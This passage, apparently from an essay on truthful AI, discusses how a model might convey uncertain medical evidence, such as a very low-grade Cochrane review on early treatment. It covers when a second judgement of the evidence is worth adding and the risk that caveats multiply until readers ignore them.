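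> A Cochrane team rated this evidence very low in 2018 and could not tell whether early treatment raises or lowers the risk. Both trials that counted cases found more among people who started early, so an increase seems more likely. That is this system's own interpretation of 33 cases, and your doctor may know of reasons to weigh them differently.

The word "leans" matters because it marks a claim as unconfident, which Evans and colleagues distinguish from a confident statement of probability. "Exactly 72% likely" suggests that the speaker has considered everything and that more research would hardly change the figure. An unconfident claim discourages people from relying on it too much and encourages them to look elsewhere. A model that put the chance of harm at 80% without qualification could therefore be negligent even if 80% were a reasonable estimate.

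They also warn that caveats can multiply until people ignore them, as they ignore terms of service. Adding a second judgement to every answer would have that effect. A second judgement is worth including when it would change a reader's decision, such as which drug to take or when to start treatment. If the only difference is that the model would rate the evidence low instead of moderate, most readers lose nothing by seeing just the published grade, and those who want the model's grade can ask for it.

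The argument doesn't apply to questions with no synthesis to defer to, such as the effect of minimum wages on jobs. Evans and colleagues use that question as an example. They would fault a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but accept a hedged one that mentions the disagreement. An answer without a grade can therefore also be defensibly truthful, though its developer has to justify the choice of studies without being able to cite a review team's published method.
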